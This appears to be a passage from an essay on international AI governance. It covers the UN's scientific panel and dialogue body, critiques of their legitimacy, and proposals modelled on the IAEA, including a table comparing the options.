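The UN has created two bodies for AI, and neither can regulate it. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026. The panel warned that governments may have lost the chance to act by the time evidence about AI's risks is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its role is scientific, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. Its first full assessment is due in 2027.

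The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for governments and other interested groups. It first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs' summary described continuing disagreement over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The next session is in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek agreement on priorities before a UN review that September.

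These bodies give countries without frontier developers a place to be heard. That matters because many developing countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or adapt, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). But under the all-affected principle, the people affected by a decision should have a say in it, and the participants in the dialogue are mainly governments, some of which don't allow their citizens to vote freely.

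McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the panel's aims conflict. The panel warns that a few companies and countries hold too much power over AI, but it also wants AI to spread quickly, which requires investment from the same companies. In Seger and colleagues' terms, the UN may share AI's use while leaving its governance concentrated.

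### Proposals for an international agency

Stronger proposals borrow from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted American bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has the smaller job of inspecting nuclear material that countries keep for themselves.

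Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. This agency would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, considers several other possibilities, including a joint international project for safety research. The table compares the main options with the four arguments.

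| Option | Say for those affected | Return on common knowledge | Protection of future people | Consent to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | Mostly through governments, and only as advice | None | Evidence only | None |
| Inspection agency | Through member governments | None | Good if it can stop dangerous training | Partial, through governments |
| Single international developer | Through member governments | Possible, if it shares profits | Fewer competing projects, but more danger of lock-in | Partial, through governments |
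| Dispersed control with an emergency brake | Varies by place | Depends on national taxes | Less danger of lock-in, but relies on good defenses | Partial, through whoever holds the brake |

An inspection agency would do more than the UN's current bodies to protect people who never agreed to AI's risks, and would concentrate less power than a single developer. But inspectors can work only where governments admit them. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. An AI agency would first need access to data centers in the United States and China, which neither government has offered.
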